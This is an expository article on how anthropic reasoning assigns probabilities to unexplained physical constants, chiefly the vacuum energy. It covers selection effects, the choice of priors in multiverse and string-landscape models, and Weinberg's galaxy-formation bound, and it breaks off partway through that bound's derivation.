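# Using anthropic reasoning to set probabilities for physical constants that theory does not fix

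## Constants without an explanation, and what our existence adds

Anthropic reasoning about physical constants assigns probabilities to a constant's possible values, taking into account that observers can only measure values in places where they can exist. Physicists use it for constants whose values no accepted theory explains, especially the energy density of empty space. The method combines a prior, which is the probability distribution over the constant's values before accounting for observers, with an estimate of how many observers would exist at each value. Its name comes from the "anthropic principle", a phrase the astrophysicist Brandon Carter introduced at a conference in 1973. Some cosmologists regard the method as an ordinary correction for a biased sample, while others object that it usually relies on universes that no one can observe.

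### Numbers put in by hand

The Standard Model of particle physics describes every known particle and every known force except gravity. Its equations contain constants, such as the mass of the electron, that the theory does not determine, so physicists must measure them before they can calculate with it. Schellekens (2013), in *Life at the Interface of Particle Physics and String Theory*, counts 18 of these constants in the older form of the model, 19 with an additional term that the model's symmetries permit, and 28 if neutrinos get their masses in the simplest way. Nobody knows why the top quark is about 340,000 times heavier than the electron.

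A constant of this sort is open, in the sense that theory would be just as consistent if it had a different value. Schellekens gives the example of doubling the electron's mass. Some other constants that physicists fit to data are not open. Nuclear physicists, for instance, measure how strongly particles called pions couple to protons and neutrons, but the deeper theory of quarks determines this strength, so no consistent theory could double it and leave everything else unchanged. A number that people can only measure today may therefore be open, or it may be one they have not yet learned to calculate. Anthropic reasoning about a constant's value starts by assuming that it is open.

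### The vacuum energy

Einstein's equations of general relativity allow a term, the cosmological constant Λ, that acts as an energy density of empty space. A positive Λ speeds up the expansion of the universe. Λ by itself is a free parameter that observers can constrain but no one can calculate from a deeper theory (Martin 2012, *Everything You Always Wanted To Know About The Cosmological Constant Problem*). Quantum fields also have energy in empty space, and the expansion depends only on the sum of that energy and the contribution from Λ. From here on, "vacuum energy" means that sum.

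A quantum field behaves like a collection of oscillators, one for each possible wave, and a quantum oscillator never comes completely to rest. Its lowest energy is ½ħω, where ω is its frequency and ħ the reduced Planck constant. The quantum part of the energy density is the sum of these lowest energies per unit volume. The number of waves per unit volume with energies up to some limit E grows as E³, and a typical wave contributes an energy of order E, so the total density grows as E⁴ and is infinite if there is no limit. (Particle physicists use units in which ħ and the speed of light equal 1, so a length is the inverse of an energy, and an energy per volume is an energy to the fourth power.) *The Cosmological Constant Problem* (Kaya and Lahey, 2026) gives the density for a single massless field as E⁴/16π².

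The physicist Steven Weinberg (1996), in *Theories of the Cosmological Constant*, stopped the sum at 100 GeV, about a hundred times the energy in a proton's mass, because physicists already knew nearly everything about the fields below that energy. Ignoring numerical factors, he obtained (100 GeV)⁴, or 10⁸ GeV⁴. Astronomers infer a value of about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁷ GeV⁴ from the accelerating expansion, discovered in 1998, so the estimate is too large by some 55 orders of magnitude. Weinberg had only an upper limit to compare with, which he rounded to 10⁻⁴⁸ GeV⁴, and he remarked that Λ would have to cancel the quantum contribution "to fifty-six decimal places".

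The more famous figure of 120 orders of magnitude comes from extending the same sum to the Planck energy, about 10¹⁹ GeV, where gravity should require a quantum treatment. Raising the limit by a factor of 10¹⁷ raises the density by a factor of 10⁶⁸, and dividing by 16π² lowers it by only about two orders of magnitude.

Neither number is a firm prediction. Martin objects that a sharp energy limit violates Lorentz invariance, the rule that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion. A calculation that obeys this rule gives each particle a contribution proportional to the fourth power of its mass, apart from a slowly varying factor. Massless photons then contribute nothing, and the result no longer depends on the Planck energy. It is still enormous. *Lectures on classical and quantum cosmology* (2022) puts the contribution associated with the Higgs field at 56 orders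 of magnitude above the observed density. Kaya and Lahey add that another respectable method, which counts only the difference from a flat or slowly expanding space, gives exactly zero in flat space. The size of the mismatch thus depends on the method of calculation, but no accepted calculation produces the small, non-zero value that astronomers find.

Weinberg saw three places to look for a solution: a hidden symmetry that makes the vacuum energy zero, a mechanism that adjusts it towards zero, and anthropic constraints. A perfect symmetry would not account for the measured value, which is not zero. Janssen (2026) acknowledges in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* that there is still no agreed explanation.

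### Selection effects and the age of the universe

A selection effect is a bias in a sample caused by the way the sample is collected. For example, suppose ten trains run on a line each morning. Five are empty, four carry 50 passengers each, and one carries 200, so the average is 40 passengers per train. If a researcher questions all the passengers, however, half of them will describe a train with 200 people on it, and none will describe an empty train. The passengers all answer truthfully, but the number of reports about each train depends on how many people are on it.

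The physicist Robert Dicke brought this kind of thinking into modern cosmology in reply to Paul Dirac. *The Road to the Anthropic Principle* (Kragh, 2010) traces the history of this episode. In 1937 Dirac pointed out that two very large numbers nearly agree. The electric force between a proton and an electron is about 10³⁹ times stronger than the gravitational force between them, and the age of the universe is about 10³⁹ times the time light takes to cross an electron (on a classical estimate of the electron's size). Dirac suspected a law behind the agreement. Since the age increases, the ratio of the forces would have to increase with it, so he concluded that gravity weakens in inverse proportion to time.

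Dicke's answer, which he developed between 1957 and 1961, was that Dirac had treated the present as if it were a random moment. Physicists contain carbon. Stars make carbon and must scatter it into space before planets and people can form from it, so nobody can ask about the age of the universe until some stars have lived out their lives. Much later, most stars will have burned out and few will be left to keep a planet warm. The question therefore gets asked at an age comparable to the lifetime of a typical star, and this lifetime follows from the constants. It is the star's supply of fuel divided by the rate at which it burns, which works out very roughly as

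T_star ≈ (ħ/mc²) × (ħc/Gm²),

where m is the mass of the proton, c the speed of light and G the strength of gravity. The first bracket is a tiny unit of time. The second is about 2 × 10³⁸, and it is large because gravity is weak. In other words, stars live long for the same reason that Dirac's ratio of forces is large, and anyone in a position to notice the coincidence will find that it holds, at least to within a few powers of ten. Gravity need not change at all.

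Kragh notes that Dicke claimed to have explained only the coincidence, not the age of the universe. Dirac was not persuaded, and said he preferred the assumption that allowed life to go on for ever. Later work went against him, and in 2004 Carter's *Anthropic Principle in Cosmology* described the rejection of weakening gravity as fairly conclusive. Dicke's argument removed Dirac's reason for thinking that gravity was weakening, though it could not by itself have shown that gravity is constant.

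Carter had turned the argument into a general principle in 1974, writing that our location in the universe is "necessarily privileged to the extent of being ..." (Carter, in *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology*). This is the weak anthropic principle, and "location" covers time as well as place. He directed it against an exaggerated form of the Copernican principle, which holds that our situation cannot be special in any respect. The weak principle is close to a truism on its own. It has consequences only when combined with some physics, which in Dicke's case was the theory of how stars burn.

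### From a range of values to a probability

Dicke could compare early, middle and late times because our own universe contains all of them. The electron's mass, however, is the same everywhere, as far as anyone can tell. Applying Dicke's reasoning to a constant therefore requires an ensemble, a set of regions or universes, real or merely possible, across which the constant varies. A multiverse is an ensemble whose members all exist. Carter introduced a "world ensemble" as a last resort; he would have preferred a deeper theory from which the constants follow. He also made a claim about constants that doesn't rely on an ensemble, the strong anthropic principle, which holds that the universe must have properties that allow observers to exist at some stage. Ellis (2011), in his *Editorial note* to a reprint of Carter's paper, reads this "must" as a deduction from the fact that we exist. On his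 reading, the deduction becomes an explanation only when the ensemble is added.

Weinberg uses a fable to show what the ensemble contributes. An astronaut lands without life-support equipment on a randomly chosen planet and finds that the air is breathable. If she was the only astronaut sent, she may reasonably infer that habitable planets are common. If a million were sent, she can infer only that habitable planets are not much rarer than one in a million, because astronauts who landed on uninhabitable planets would have died and could not be considering the question.

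An ensemble supports two kinds of conclusion, which Carter already distinguished. The first is that a feature may belong to every universe that contains observers. For a constant, this yields a bound, because nobody will ever measure a value outside a certain range, called the anthropic range. Weinberg's 1987 limit on the vacuum energy, above which galaxies could not form, is a bound of this kind. Such a bound does not determine where in the range the measured value should lie. That requires a distribution that makes some permitted values likelier than others, and Carter saw that this requires a probability measure over the ensemble. In 1974 he considered what holds in "most" universes with observers. By 2004 he was spreading the probability evenly over the observers, so that a universe with many observers counts for more than a universe with few. The difference matters in the train example,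 where the crowded train is one in five of the trains with anyone on board, but its passengers make half of the reports.

The calculation has a simple general form. For a constant x,

P_obs(x) = P_prior(x) N(x) / ∫ P_prior(x′) N(x′) dx′.

P_prior(x) is the prior, which in a multiverse can be read as the share of regions where the constant has the value x. N(x) is the anthropic weight, a factor proportional to the number of observers in a region with that value. The denominator integrates the same product over all values x′ so that the probabilities total one. Because of this division, only the ratios between the weights matter; if every region held a thousand times as many observers, P_obs(x) would be the same. P_obs(x) is then the share of all observers who measure the value x. For a continuous constant, P_prior(x) and P_obs(x) are strictly probabilities per unit interval of x. Weinberg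 used a formula of this form for the vacuum energy in 1996.

A bound is a special case in which we know where N is zero and treat it as constant everywhere else. If a theory fixes the constant at a single value that permits observers, all the prior probability is on that value, so the weight makes no difference.

Suppose there are four equally common kinds of region, A, B, C and D, with relative numbers of observers 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.

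| Kind of region | Prior | Relative number of observers | Product | Share of observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 1 | 0.25 | 62.5% |
| B | 25% | 0.5 | 0.125 | 31.25% |
| C | 25% | 0.1 | 0.025 | 6.25% |
| D | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The products add up to 0.4, and dividing each by 0.4 gives the last column. Someone who knew only the bound would rule out D and give A, B and C a third each. The weights shift most of the probability to A, though one observer in sixteen still lives in C and would be wrong to think anything had gone wrong. The result depends just as much on the prior. If regions of kind C were ten times as common as each of the others, and the number of observers in each region stayed the same, the shares would become 40%, 20%, 40% and 0%.

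A physicist applying the formula to a real constant needs a prior, but she is using the formula because she has no theory of the constant. She also needs a weight, but nobody knows how to count observers in a universe unlike ours. Even with both, the formula gives only the distribution of observers over the values. To work out what we should expect to measure, she also needs a reason to regard us as typical of those observers. Philosophers have proposed competing rules for this step, the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions.

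## Choosing a prior when no theory supplies one

Weinberg argued that a physicist can choose a prior for the vacuum energy without knowing the theory behind it, because almost any smooth prior is nearly flat across the narrow range of values that observers could measure. The best-known predictions of the vacuum energy rest on this argument, and physicists have since tested it on explicit models of how the vacuum energy might vary.

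### The case for a flat prior

Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg (1997), in *Likely Values of the Cosmological Constant*, begin with a prior P(ρ) that is some smooth function of the vacuum energy ρ and does nothing unusual near ρ = 0. Close to zero, such a function has the expansion

P(ρ) = P(0) + P′(0)ρ + ½P″(0)ρ² + …

How quickly the later terms grow depends on the energies at which the unknown physics operates. If these are as low as 100 GeV, the prior changes substantially only when ρ changes by about 10⁸ GeV⁴. Galaxies can form only if ρ is below roughly 1,000 times the observed value, or 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴ GeV⁴. Across that range the prior changes by less than one part in 10⁵¹, and a higher energy scale would make the change even smaller. The later terms are therefore negligible, and the remaining term, P(0), cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula. The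 distribution of measured values is then the anthropic weight divided by its total.

The argument depends on zero not being a special value of ρ. Martel and colleagues reject priors proportional to some power of ρ because these would either vanish or become infinite at ρ = 0. Known physics gives zero no special status, because the vacuum energy is zero only if large, unrelated contributions happen to cancel exactly. Martel and colleagues compare this to the temperature of Antarctic ice. The distribution of temperatures must fall to zero at absolute zero and at 0 °C, since there is no ice beyond those limits. But nobody would expect it to vanish or become infinite at 0 °F, which is an ordinary temperature for ice and is zero only because of the scale. The prior may well contain terms that grow with ρ, but at such small values the constant term is much larger.

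A flat prior favours large values within the permitted range. If every value up to some maximum had equal weight, nine observers in ten would measure more than a tenth of the maximum. *Predictive Landscapes and New Physics at a TeV* describes this as living dangerously, meaning that a typical universe with observers is not far from the point where galaxies, or whatever else observers need, would not exist.

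### How the choice of variable changes the answer

The prior could also be flat in the energy scale E of the vacuum energy, where ρ = E⁴. This makes small values of ρ much more likely than a prior flat in ρ does, because dE is proportional to ρ^(−3/4) dρ. If ρ can range from zero to 1,000 times its observed value, and every value in that range has the same anthropic weight, a prior flat in ρ gives a chance of 1/1,000, or 0.1%, that ρ is at most its observed value. A prior flat in E gives (1/1,000)^(1/4), or about 18%.

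| Prior density | Range of α | Chance that α ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| proportional to α | 0 to 1,000 | 0.0001% |
| constant (flat in α) | 0 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| proportional to α^(−0.5) | 0 to 1,000 | 3.2% |
| proportional to α^(−0.75) (flat in E) | 0 to 1,000 | 18% |
| proportional to 1/α (flat in log α) | 0.001 to 1,000 | 50% |
| proportional to 1/α (flat in log α) | 0.000001 to 1,000 | 67% |

The last two rows use a prior that is popular when people do not know a quantity's order of magnitude, since it gives every factor of ten the same probability. It needs a lower limit above zero, and the answer depends on which limit is chosen. There are infinitely many factors of ten between zero and any positive number, so as the limit approaches zero, all the probability concentrates near zero. The prior also cannot cover negative values, because they have no logarithm, yet most models of a varying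 vacuum energy include them.

Weinberg's argument gives a reason to prefer a prior flat in ρ to one flat in E. The vacuum energy is a sum of positive and negative terms, and zero need not be a special value for such a sum. A prior that is flat in some other variable y has density |dy/dρ| in ρ. If y changes smoothly with ρ on the scales of particle physics, and its slope at ρ = 0 is neither zero nor infinite, then the slope is practically constant across the anthropic range and the prior is nearly flat in ρ too. E and log ρ give different answers because their slopes become infinite at zero. Choosing a prior flat in either one assumes that zero is special, and the result of a star-formation calculation discussed later depends on whether one makes that assumption.

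This defence does not extend to constants with a wide anthropic range. Sandora (2025), in *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability*, assumes the strengths of the forces are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, but notes that each strength is the square of a charge, so a prior flat in the charge would also be reasonable. The strength of electromagnetism is about 1/137. The chance of a value this small or smaller is 0.7% with a prior flat in the strength and 8.5% with one flat in the charge. For the numbers that set the masses of electrons and quarks, Sandora uses a prior flat in the logarithm, partly because the measured masses fit it. A later section examines whether this is circular. Sandora also reports that reasonable changes of prior affected the results less than changes in assumptions about habitability, though this finding covers only the priors that Sandora and colleagues tried.

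### Priors from a slowly changing field

A model of how a constant varies can settle which variable the prior is flat in. Physicists have such a model for dark matter made of axions, hypothetical light particles that come up again later. For the vacuum energy, Garriga and Vilenkin (1999), in *On likely values of the cosmological constant*, considered a scalar field φ, a quantity with a single numerical value at each point in space, whose energy density V(φ) acts as the vacuum energy. During inflation, the burst of rapid expansion that most cosmologists place at the start of our universe, quantum fluctuations would have pushed φ to different values in different regions. If V is small enough not to affect the rate of inflation, every value of φ is equally likely. The prior is then flat in φ, and converting it to the vacuum energy gives

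P_prior(ρ) ∝ 1/|V′(φ)|,

where V′ is the slope of V. Where V is steep, a small change in φ carries the energy quickly past any given value, so few regions end up with that value.

V can be treated as a constant only if φ has hardly moved in billions of years, which requires a slope below about 10⁻¹²² in Planck units. On such a gentle slope, φ has to change enormously to alter ρ even slightly, so the tiny anthropic range of ρ corresponds to a range of φ much wider than the Planck energy. Garriga and Vilenkin saw no reason why the slope should stay the same over such a wide range, and concluded that what they called "Weinberg's conjecture" would not hold in general.

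Their examples went both ways. When V is a large constant plus a term in φ² that nearly cancels it, the prior is flat to extraordinary accuracy. A "washboard" potential, a steady slope with ripples on it, is different:

V = ρ_Λ + Aφ + B sin(φ/M), which gives P_prior ∝ 1/[A + (B/M) cos(φ/M)].

If B/M is half of A, the prior is three times higher where the washboard is shallowest than where it is steepest. Garriga and Vilenkin also considered the case where an unknown mechanism sets the true cosmological constant to zero and leaves only V ∝ φⁿ. Zero is then special because it is the bottom of the potential, and the prior is proportional to ρ^(−(n−1)/n). For n = 4 this is ρ^(−3/4), the same as a prior flat in the energy scale.

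Weinberg (2000), in *A Priori Probability Distribution of the Cosmological Constant*, agreed that φ could vary a great deal across the anthropic range, but argued that the slope of V usually would not. It depends on what makes the potential so shallow. Suppose V(φ) = V₁f(λφ), where V₁ is a large energy density typical of particle physics, f is an ordinary function, and λ is a very small number. Reducing λ stretches the graph of V sideways, which lowers the slope without changing the shape. For ρ to be in the anthropic range, λφ must be very close to a point a where f crosses zero. The fractional change in the slope across the range is then about

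(V_max/V₁) × |f″(a)|/f′(a)²,

where V_max is the largest vacuum energy at which galaxies form. λ has dropped out. The first factor is at most around 10⁻⁵¹, so the prior is flat unless f happens to be almost level exactly where it crosses zero. A stretched washboard gives a flat prior as well. Garriga and Vilenkin had kept the width of the ripples fixed and made the washboard shallow by shrinking A and B, and Weinberg accepted that the prior could then vary. He regarded such potentials as exceptional.

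By 2003 Garriga and Vilenkin had largely accepted this view. In *Testable anthropic predictions for dark energy* they found that ripples of fixed width average out if they are much narrower than the Planck energy, because the anthropic range then covers so many of them. To spoil the flat prior, the ripples must be at least about as wide as the Planck energy, and their height must be close to the width of the anthropic range, although nothing else in the model requires such a height. Garriga and Vilenkin also checked whether inflation distorts the prior. Regions with more vacuum energy inflate slightly faster, and if this advantage builds up for long enough, the prior rises exponentially with vacuum energy. Observations rule out a strong effect of this kind, a moderate one requires an unlikely match between separate parts of the physics, and in a wide class of models the effect is negligible.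 They concluded that a flat prior is generic but not inevitable.

The two sides therefore ended close together, but "generic" is itself a judgement about probability. It means that most models of the right kind give a flat prior, and nobody has a distribution over models. *Screams for Explanation* (2018) raises this problem for fine-tuning arguments in general. If someone proposes a distribution with a width of only 10⁻¹⁴, a physicist will object that the distribution is itself finely tuned. But this objection relies on a probability distribution over probability distributions, which also needs justifying, and the regress stops only when somebody postulates that one distribution is better than the rest. Weinberg's argument is less vulnerable than most because it covers every distribution that is smooth on a scale of 10⁸ GeV⁴ or more, but it still assumes that the true distribution is one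 of these.

The models also have the drawback of explaining one tiny number by assuming another. In the φ² example, the mass associated with the field must be far below 10⁻¹²² of the Planck mass. Garriga and Vilenkin suggested that exponentially weak quantum effects could produce such a mass, but in *Solutions to the cosmological constant problems* (2000) they conceded that the required values "do not appear very natural".

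Weinberg also considered priors with sharp peaks. In the 1980s several physicists, including Stephen Hawking, argued that quantum gravity produces an infinite peak at exactly zero, though others disputed the calculation. Weinberg accepted that if the peak were real, anthropic reasoning would be neither applicable nor necessary. A peak outside the anthropic range makes no difference as long as the prior has a smooth background within that range, because no observer will measure the peak value. Without that background, the prior leaves no regions with observers, so the theory conflicts with the fact that we exist.

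### What a string-theory landscape would supply

String theory might replace the continuous range of vacuum energies with a very long list of separate values. The theory requires extra dimensions of space, which can curl up in many different ways. Each long-lasting arrangement, called a vacuum, has its own constants. Physicists call the collection the landscape and often estimate that it contains around 10⁵⁰⁰ vacua.

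Bousso and Polchinski (2000), in *Quantization of Four-form Fluxes and Dynamical Neutralization of the Cosmological Constant*, showed how such a list could include values as small as ours. The vacuum energy in their model depends on fluxes, which are fields that come in whole-number units. With J kinds of flux,

ρ = ρ_bare + ½(n₁²q₁² + n₂²q₂² + … + n_J²q_J²),

where ρ_bare is large and negative, each n is a whole number, and each q is the size of one unit. A single kind of flux leaves gaps that are far too wide. *String Cosmology* puts the gap at about 10⁻⁹⁰ in Planck units even when unusually large extra dimensions help to narrow it, while the observed vacuum energy is about 10⁻¹²⁰. With around 100 kinds of flux there are so many combinations that some of the sums almost exactly cancel ρ_bare, even though none of the q's is especially small.

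A list of possible values is not yet a prior, because some vacua may fill far more space than others. In these models a region in one vacuum occasionally produces an expanding bubble of another. Further bubbles form inside it, and the vacuum energy steps up or down each time. The prior depends on how often this process arrives at each vacuum. (It produces infinitely many bubbles of every kind, so even relative abundances require a counting rule, which is the subject of a later section.)

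Garriga and Vilenkin found in 2000 that a model with one flux and extremely small steps gives a nearly flat prior, since steps up and down are almost equally likely during inflation. They doubted that this would hold in models with many fluxes. Two vacua with nearly the same total energy can have completely different fluxes, so there is no reason to expect them to be equally common, and other physics may also differ between them.

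Schwartz-Perlov and Vilenkin (2006), in *Probabilities in the Bousso-Polchinski multiverse*, did the calculation for a small version with seven fluxes and about ten million vacua. The abundances differed by more than 300 orders of magnitude, often between vacua with very similar energies, a distribution they called "staggered". A region must pass through a series of bubbles to get from the most durable vacuum to any other, and the rate of each step depends exponentially on the fluxes. Vacua with similar energies may be reached by very different routes. *Probabilities in the Arkani-Hamed-Dimopolous-Kachru landscape* reports the same pattern in a second, simpler landscape.

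If the true prior is staggered, the outcome depends on how many vacua fall within the anthropic range. Schwartz-Perlov and Vilenkin reasoned that a few thousand would be far too few to average out abundances that differ by 300 orders of magnitude. The most common vacuum might then lie well outside the usual range. They give the example of a vacuum with a million times our vacuum energy, where only a fraction 10⁻¹¹⁰ of matter ends up in galaxies. If this vacuum is 10²⁰⁰ times as common as the others, it still contains nearly all observers, who live in isolated galaxies and can see almost nothing beyond them. If the range held vastly more vacua, the irregularities could average out and leave an effectively flat prior.

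Olum and Schwartz-Perlov (2007), in *Anthropic prediction in a large toy landscape*, tested this with the full 10⁵⁰⁰ vacua, simplifying the calculation by giving every step in the vacuum energy the same size. With steps of about 1 in Planck units, the prior was effectively flat across the anthropic range. With steps of 10⁻⁴, a typical observer would find only about 10⁻¹³ of matter in galaxies, compared with about 85% in our universe on the same approximation. Schwartz-Perlov (2008), in *Anthropic prediction for a large multi-jump landscape*, allowed steps of many sizes and again found a flat prior when they were large, and possibly an uneven one when they were small. The result also depends on the rule for counting vacua. Bousso and Yang (2007), in *Landscape Predictions from Cosmological Vacuum Selection*, applied a different rule to models with hundreds of fluxes and found no such unevenness.

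These results weaken Weinberg's argument without refuting it. He assumed that the prior is smooth, but in a landscape its smoothness has to be calculated. Physicists do not yet know the step sizes or the correct counting rule, so they cannot say whether string theory supports the flat prior.

### Flat priors on an infinite range

Philosophers have raised a more basic objection, mostly against the argument that a designer must have chosen the constants because life-permitting values are so improbable. McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup (2001), in *Probabilities and the Fine‐Tuning Argument*, and Colyvan, Garfield and Priest (2005), in *Problems with the Argument from Fine Tuning*, point out that this improbability may not be well defined. If a constant could be any real number and all values are equally likely, the probability density must be the same everywhere. A positive density would then add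 up to infinity over the whole line, and a density of zero would add up to zero, so neither gives the total of one that a probability distribution requires.

The nearest substitute is to compare lengths. Any finite interval is an infinitely small part of an infinite line, so its probability is zero. This holds whether the life-permitting range is one part in a thousand wide or twenty billion units wide. Pruss (2005) explains the objection in *Fine- and coarse-tuning, normalizability, and probabilistic reasoning*: an argument from "fine" tuning becomes no better than one from absurdly "coarse" tuning. Pruss is willing to defend the coarse version. Colyvan and colleagues add that the standard rule for updating on evidence can never raise a probability of zero.

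Wenmackers (2023), in *Uniform probability in cosmology*, treats the problem as a case of an older paradox, the fair lottery on the natural numbers. Such a lottery seems conceivable, but standard probability theory forbids it because the chances of the infinitely many tickets must add up to the chance that some ticket wins. She sets out four alternative formalisms that permit the lottery, so it is the standard axioms that rule it out, not the idea of fairness.

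A finite range would avoid the problem, but Colyvan and colleagues argue that any such range looks hand-picked, because it must be large enough to make the life-permitting values improbable and small enough to keep their probability above zero. Barnes (2017), in *Fine-Tuning in the Context of Bayesian Theory Testing*, replies that the difficulty affects every physical theory with a free parameter, and that physicists already have ways to handle it. The Planck scale limits quantities that have units, such as masses, and quantities without units need not have a uniform prior. *Is Cosmological Tuning Fine or Coarse?* (2021) agrees with the critics about uniform priors on infinite ranges and counts Barnes among those who simply assume a finite range.

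Weinberg's calculation does not require settling this. The designer argument depends on the whole range of possible values because it concerns the chance that a constant falls in the anthropic range at all, whereas an anthropic prediction concerns where in that range we should expect our own value to be. Suppose the prior is flat up to 10⁸ GeV⁴ and zero beyond. The chance of landing in the anthropic range is then about 3 × 10⁻⁵². If the prior is flat all the way to the Planck density of 10⁷⁶ GeV⁴, the chance falls to 3 × 10⁻¹²⁰. The formula divides by this chance, so the distribution within the anthropic range is the same in both cases, and it stays the same however wide the flat prior becomes. The objection returns if someone compares a multiverse with a rival explanation on the ground that the observed value would otherwise be improbable, because that argument depends on how improbable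 the value is.

### What the prior is a probability of

In a multiverse the prior can be a frequency. In their 2003 paper, Garriga and Vilenkin define it as the fraction of space in which the vacuum energy has a given value. They measure this fraction in a way that later expansion doesn't affect. Schwartz-Perlov and Vilenkin avoid the word "prior" because it usually describes somebody's ignorance or prejudice, whereas the volume fraction is a physical quantity that a complete theory should let us calculate.

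Until a theory supplies the prior, anyone who writes down a flat one is also expressing a degree of belief about which theory is correct. A single calculation can combine such beliefs with the frequencies each theory predicts. Suppose a physicist gives equal credence to a model in which the volume fraction is flat in ρ and one in which it is flat in E. On the simple range used in the table, the chance of α ≤ 1 is 0.1% in the first model and 18% in the second, so her probability is about 9%. (This ignores whether a model should gain credence by containing more observers, which the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions answer differently.) The 9% reflects her uncertainty about which model is correct and would change if she learned more about the physics, so it is not a frequency in either multiverse.

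If there is only one universe, probabilities can only be degrees of belief, and a flat prior becomes harder to defend. Norton (2010) argues that spreading probability thinly over many possibilities confuses having no evidence for something with having evidence against it. A prior that gives α ≤ 1 a chance of 0.1% treats small values as strongly disfavoured. In a multiverse, this could reflect how rare regions with such values are, but someone who knows nothing about the origin of a single universe has no grounds for it. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) makes the same point about the vacuum energy: a uniform prior expresses a definite opinion, that the value is three times as likely to lie in any given third of the range as in any given ninth. Norton requires a true representation of ignorance to stay the same when we redescribe the quantity, and a uniform distribution does not, as the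 difference between ρ and E shows.

Colyvan and colleagues also argue that if we do not know the shape of the prior, the constant's life-permitting value is at least as good a reason to think the prior is concentrated on such values as it is to believe in a designer. Proponents of the multiverse have to answer this suggestion too, preferably with a mechanism that spreads the constant over a wider range.

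Hartle (2004) argues in *Anthropic Reasoning and Quantum Cosmology* that anthropic reasoning must start from a physical mechanism that sets the probabilities. In quantum mechanics, predictions about the universe require a law for how it changes with time and a quantum state as its initial condition. Together these determine whether a constant can vary and how probable each value is. Hartle distinguishes three outcomes. If the theory concentrates the probability around one value, anthropic reasoning is unnecessary. If it spreads the probability over many values that remain possible even after we take our existence into account, physicists might as well measure the constant and use the result to predict other things. Anthropic reasoning helps to explain the value only if the theory allows a wide spread and our existence narrows it.

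We also cannot replace the theory with complete ignorance of the initial state. Hartle represents such ignorance by giving every possible state the same probability, which is a physical hypothesis like any other. This hypothesis is false because it predicts a universe in thermal equilibrium at infinite temperature, which is plainly not the one we live in.

Weinberg's argument meets part of Hartle's demand. It shows that a wide range of theories would give the same flat prior, so we do not need to know which of them is true. But the vacuum energy varies in all of these theories. Martel and colleagues take this assumption from proposals about inflation and quantum gravity, and nobody has confirmed any of them.

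## Calculating a distribution for the vacuum energy

With a flat prior, the probability of measuring a given vacuum energy depends only on how many observers would exist at that value. Steven Weinberg and others estimated this number from how gravity gathers matter into galaxies, which physicists can calculate without knowing how life begins. They developed the calculation in stages between 1987 and 1997, just before astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating.

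### How the vacuum energy affects galaxies

The early universe was almost perfectly uniform. Regions slightly denser than average had stronger gravity, which slowed their expansion, so they became denser compared with their surroundings. Some eventually stopped expanding and collapsed into galaxies or clusters of galaxies.

A positive vacuum energy works against gravitational collapse. Matter thins out as space expands, but the density of vacuum energy stays constant and eventually exceeds that of matter. The expansion then accelerates and carries matter apart faster than gravity can gather it. Martel and Shapiro (1999), in *The asymptotic collapsed fraction in an eternal universe*, call this "freeze-out". Afterwards, only regions that are already much denser than average can collapse. In a flat universe containing only matter, all the matter would eventually fall into collapsed objects,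 but with a positive vacuum energy, some of it never does. A larger vacuum energy brings freeze-out earlier, and if freeze-out comes before anything has collapsed, the universe will only ever contain thin gas.

Galaxies that have already formed survive because their own gravity holds them together, but anthropic arguments before 1987 had not used this fact. Linde (2003), in *Inflation, Quantum Cosmology and the Anthropic Principle*, recalls that in 1984 and 1986 he limited the vacuum energy to about ten times the present density of the universe, arguing that a much larger value would by now have spread matter too thinly for life. Weinberg (1987), in *Anthropic bound on the cosmological constant*, argued that in a universe that does not recollapse, the only limit is that gravitationally bound objects must be able to form, which permits much larger values.

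A negative vacuum energy adds to the pull of gravity. It helps matter to clump, but it also brings the expansion of the whole universe to a halt and reverses it. Writing ρ_V for the vacuum energy, Weinberg gives the time from the big bang to the final collapse as

T = (2π/3) √(3 / (8πG|ρ_V|)).

If the vacuum energy had the same magnitude as ours but were negative, the universe would recollapse after about 35 billion years. If its magnitude were also a hundred times greater, the universe would last only about 3.5 billion years, less than the present age of the Earth. Weinberg assumed that stars can support life for a very long time, so a universe that recollapsed early would lose most of its potential observers. He therefore expected negative values to contribute little and left them out of his calculation. Martel and colleagues did the same, so their probabilities apply only if the vacuum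 energy is positive.

### Weinberg's bound

To find out how much vacuum energy galaxies can tolerate, Weinberg considered a single dense sphere at recombination, the time about 380,000 years after the big bang when the first atoms formed. Space has since stretched by a factor of about 1,000, so matter was then about 10⁹ times denser than it is today. Let ρ be the mean density of matter at recombination and δ the fractional overdensity of the sphere, so that δ = 0.002 means 0.2% denser than average. If R is the radius of the sphere divided by its radius at recombination, then

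(dR/dt)² = (8πG/3) [ρ/R + ρ_V R² − (5/3)δρ].

The last term comes from the extra mass. It is (5/3)δρ instead of δρ because the extra mass has already slowed the sphere's expansion a little by recombination.

The sphere can collapse only if it first stops expanding, which requires the terms in the bracket to add up to zero. As the sphere grows, the matter term ρ/R falls and the vacuum term ρ_V R² rises, so their sum has a minimum. This occurs when the matter in the sphere has thinned to twice the density of the vacuum energy, and the sum is then 3(ρ²ρ_V/4)^(1/3). If this is still larger than (5/3)δρ, the sphere never stops, and beyond this point the vacuum energy drives it apart. Requiring it to be smaller, and cubing both sides, gives Weinberg's condition for collapse:

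ρ_V < (500/729) δ³ρ.

With ρ at 10⁹ times today's matter density, a sphere with δ = 0.002 can collapse only if the vacuum energy is below about 5.5 times today's matter density. For a sphere with δ = 0.005, the limit is about 86 times. The overdensity is only two and a half times greater, but the limit depends on its cube. Bousso, Harnik and colleagues (2007) give the measured vacuum energy as about 2.3 times today's matter density in *Predicting the Cosmological Constant from the Causal Entropic Principle*. In our universe, a sphere therefore needs a δ of at least about 0.0015 to collapse.

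The bound does not require a direct measurement of δ, because distant galaxies show how early some regions collapsed. Without vacuum energy, a sphere finishes collapsing when the mean density of the universe has fallen to

ρ_coll = (500/243π²) δ³ρ.

This contains the same combination δ³ρ as the condition for collapse, so dividing one by the other leaves

ρ_V < (π²/3) ρ_coll.

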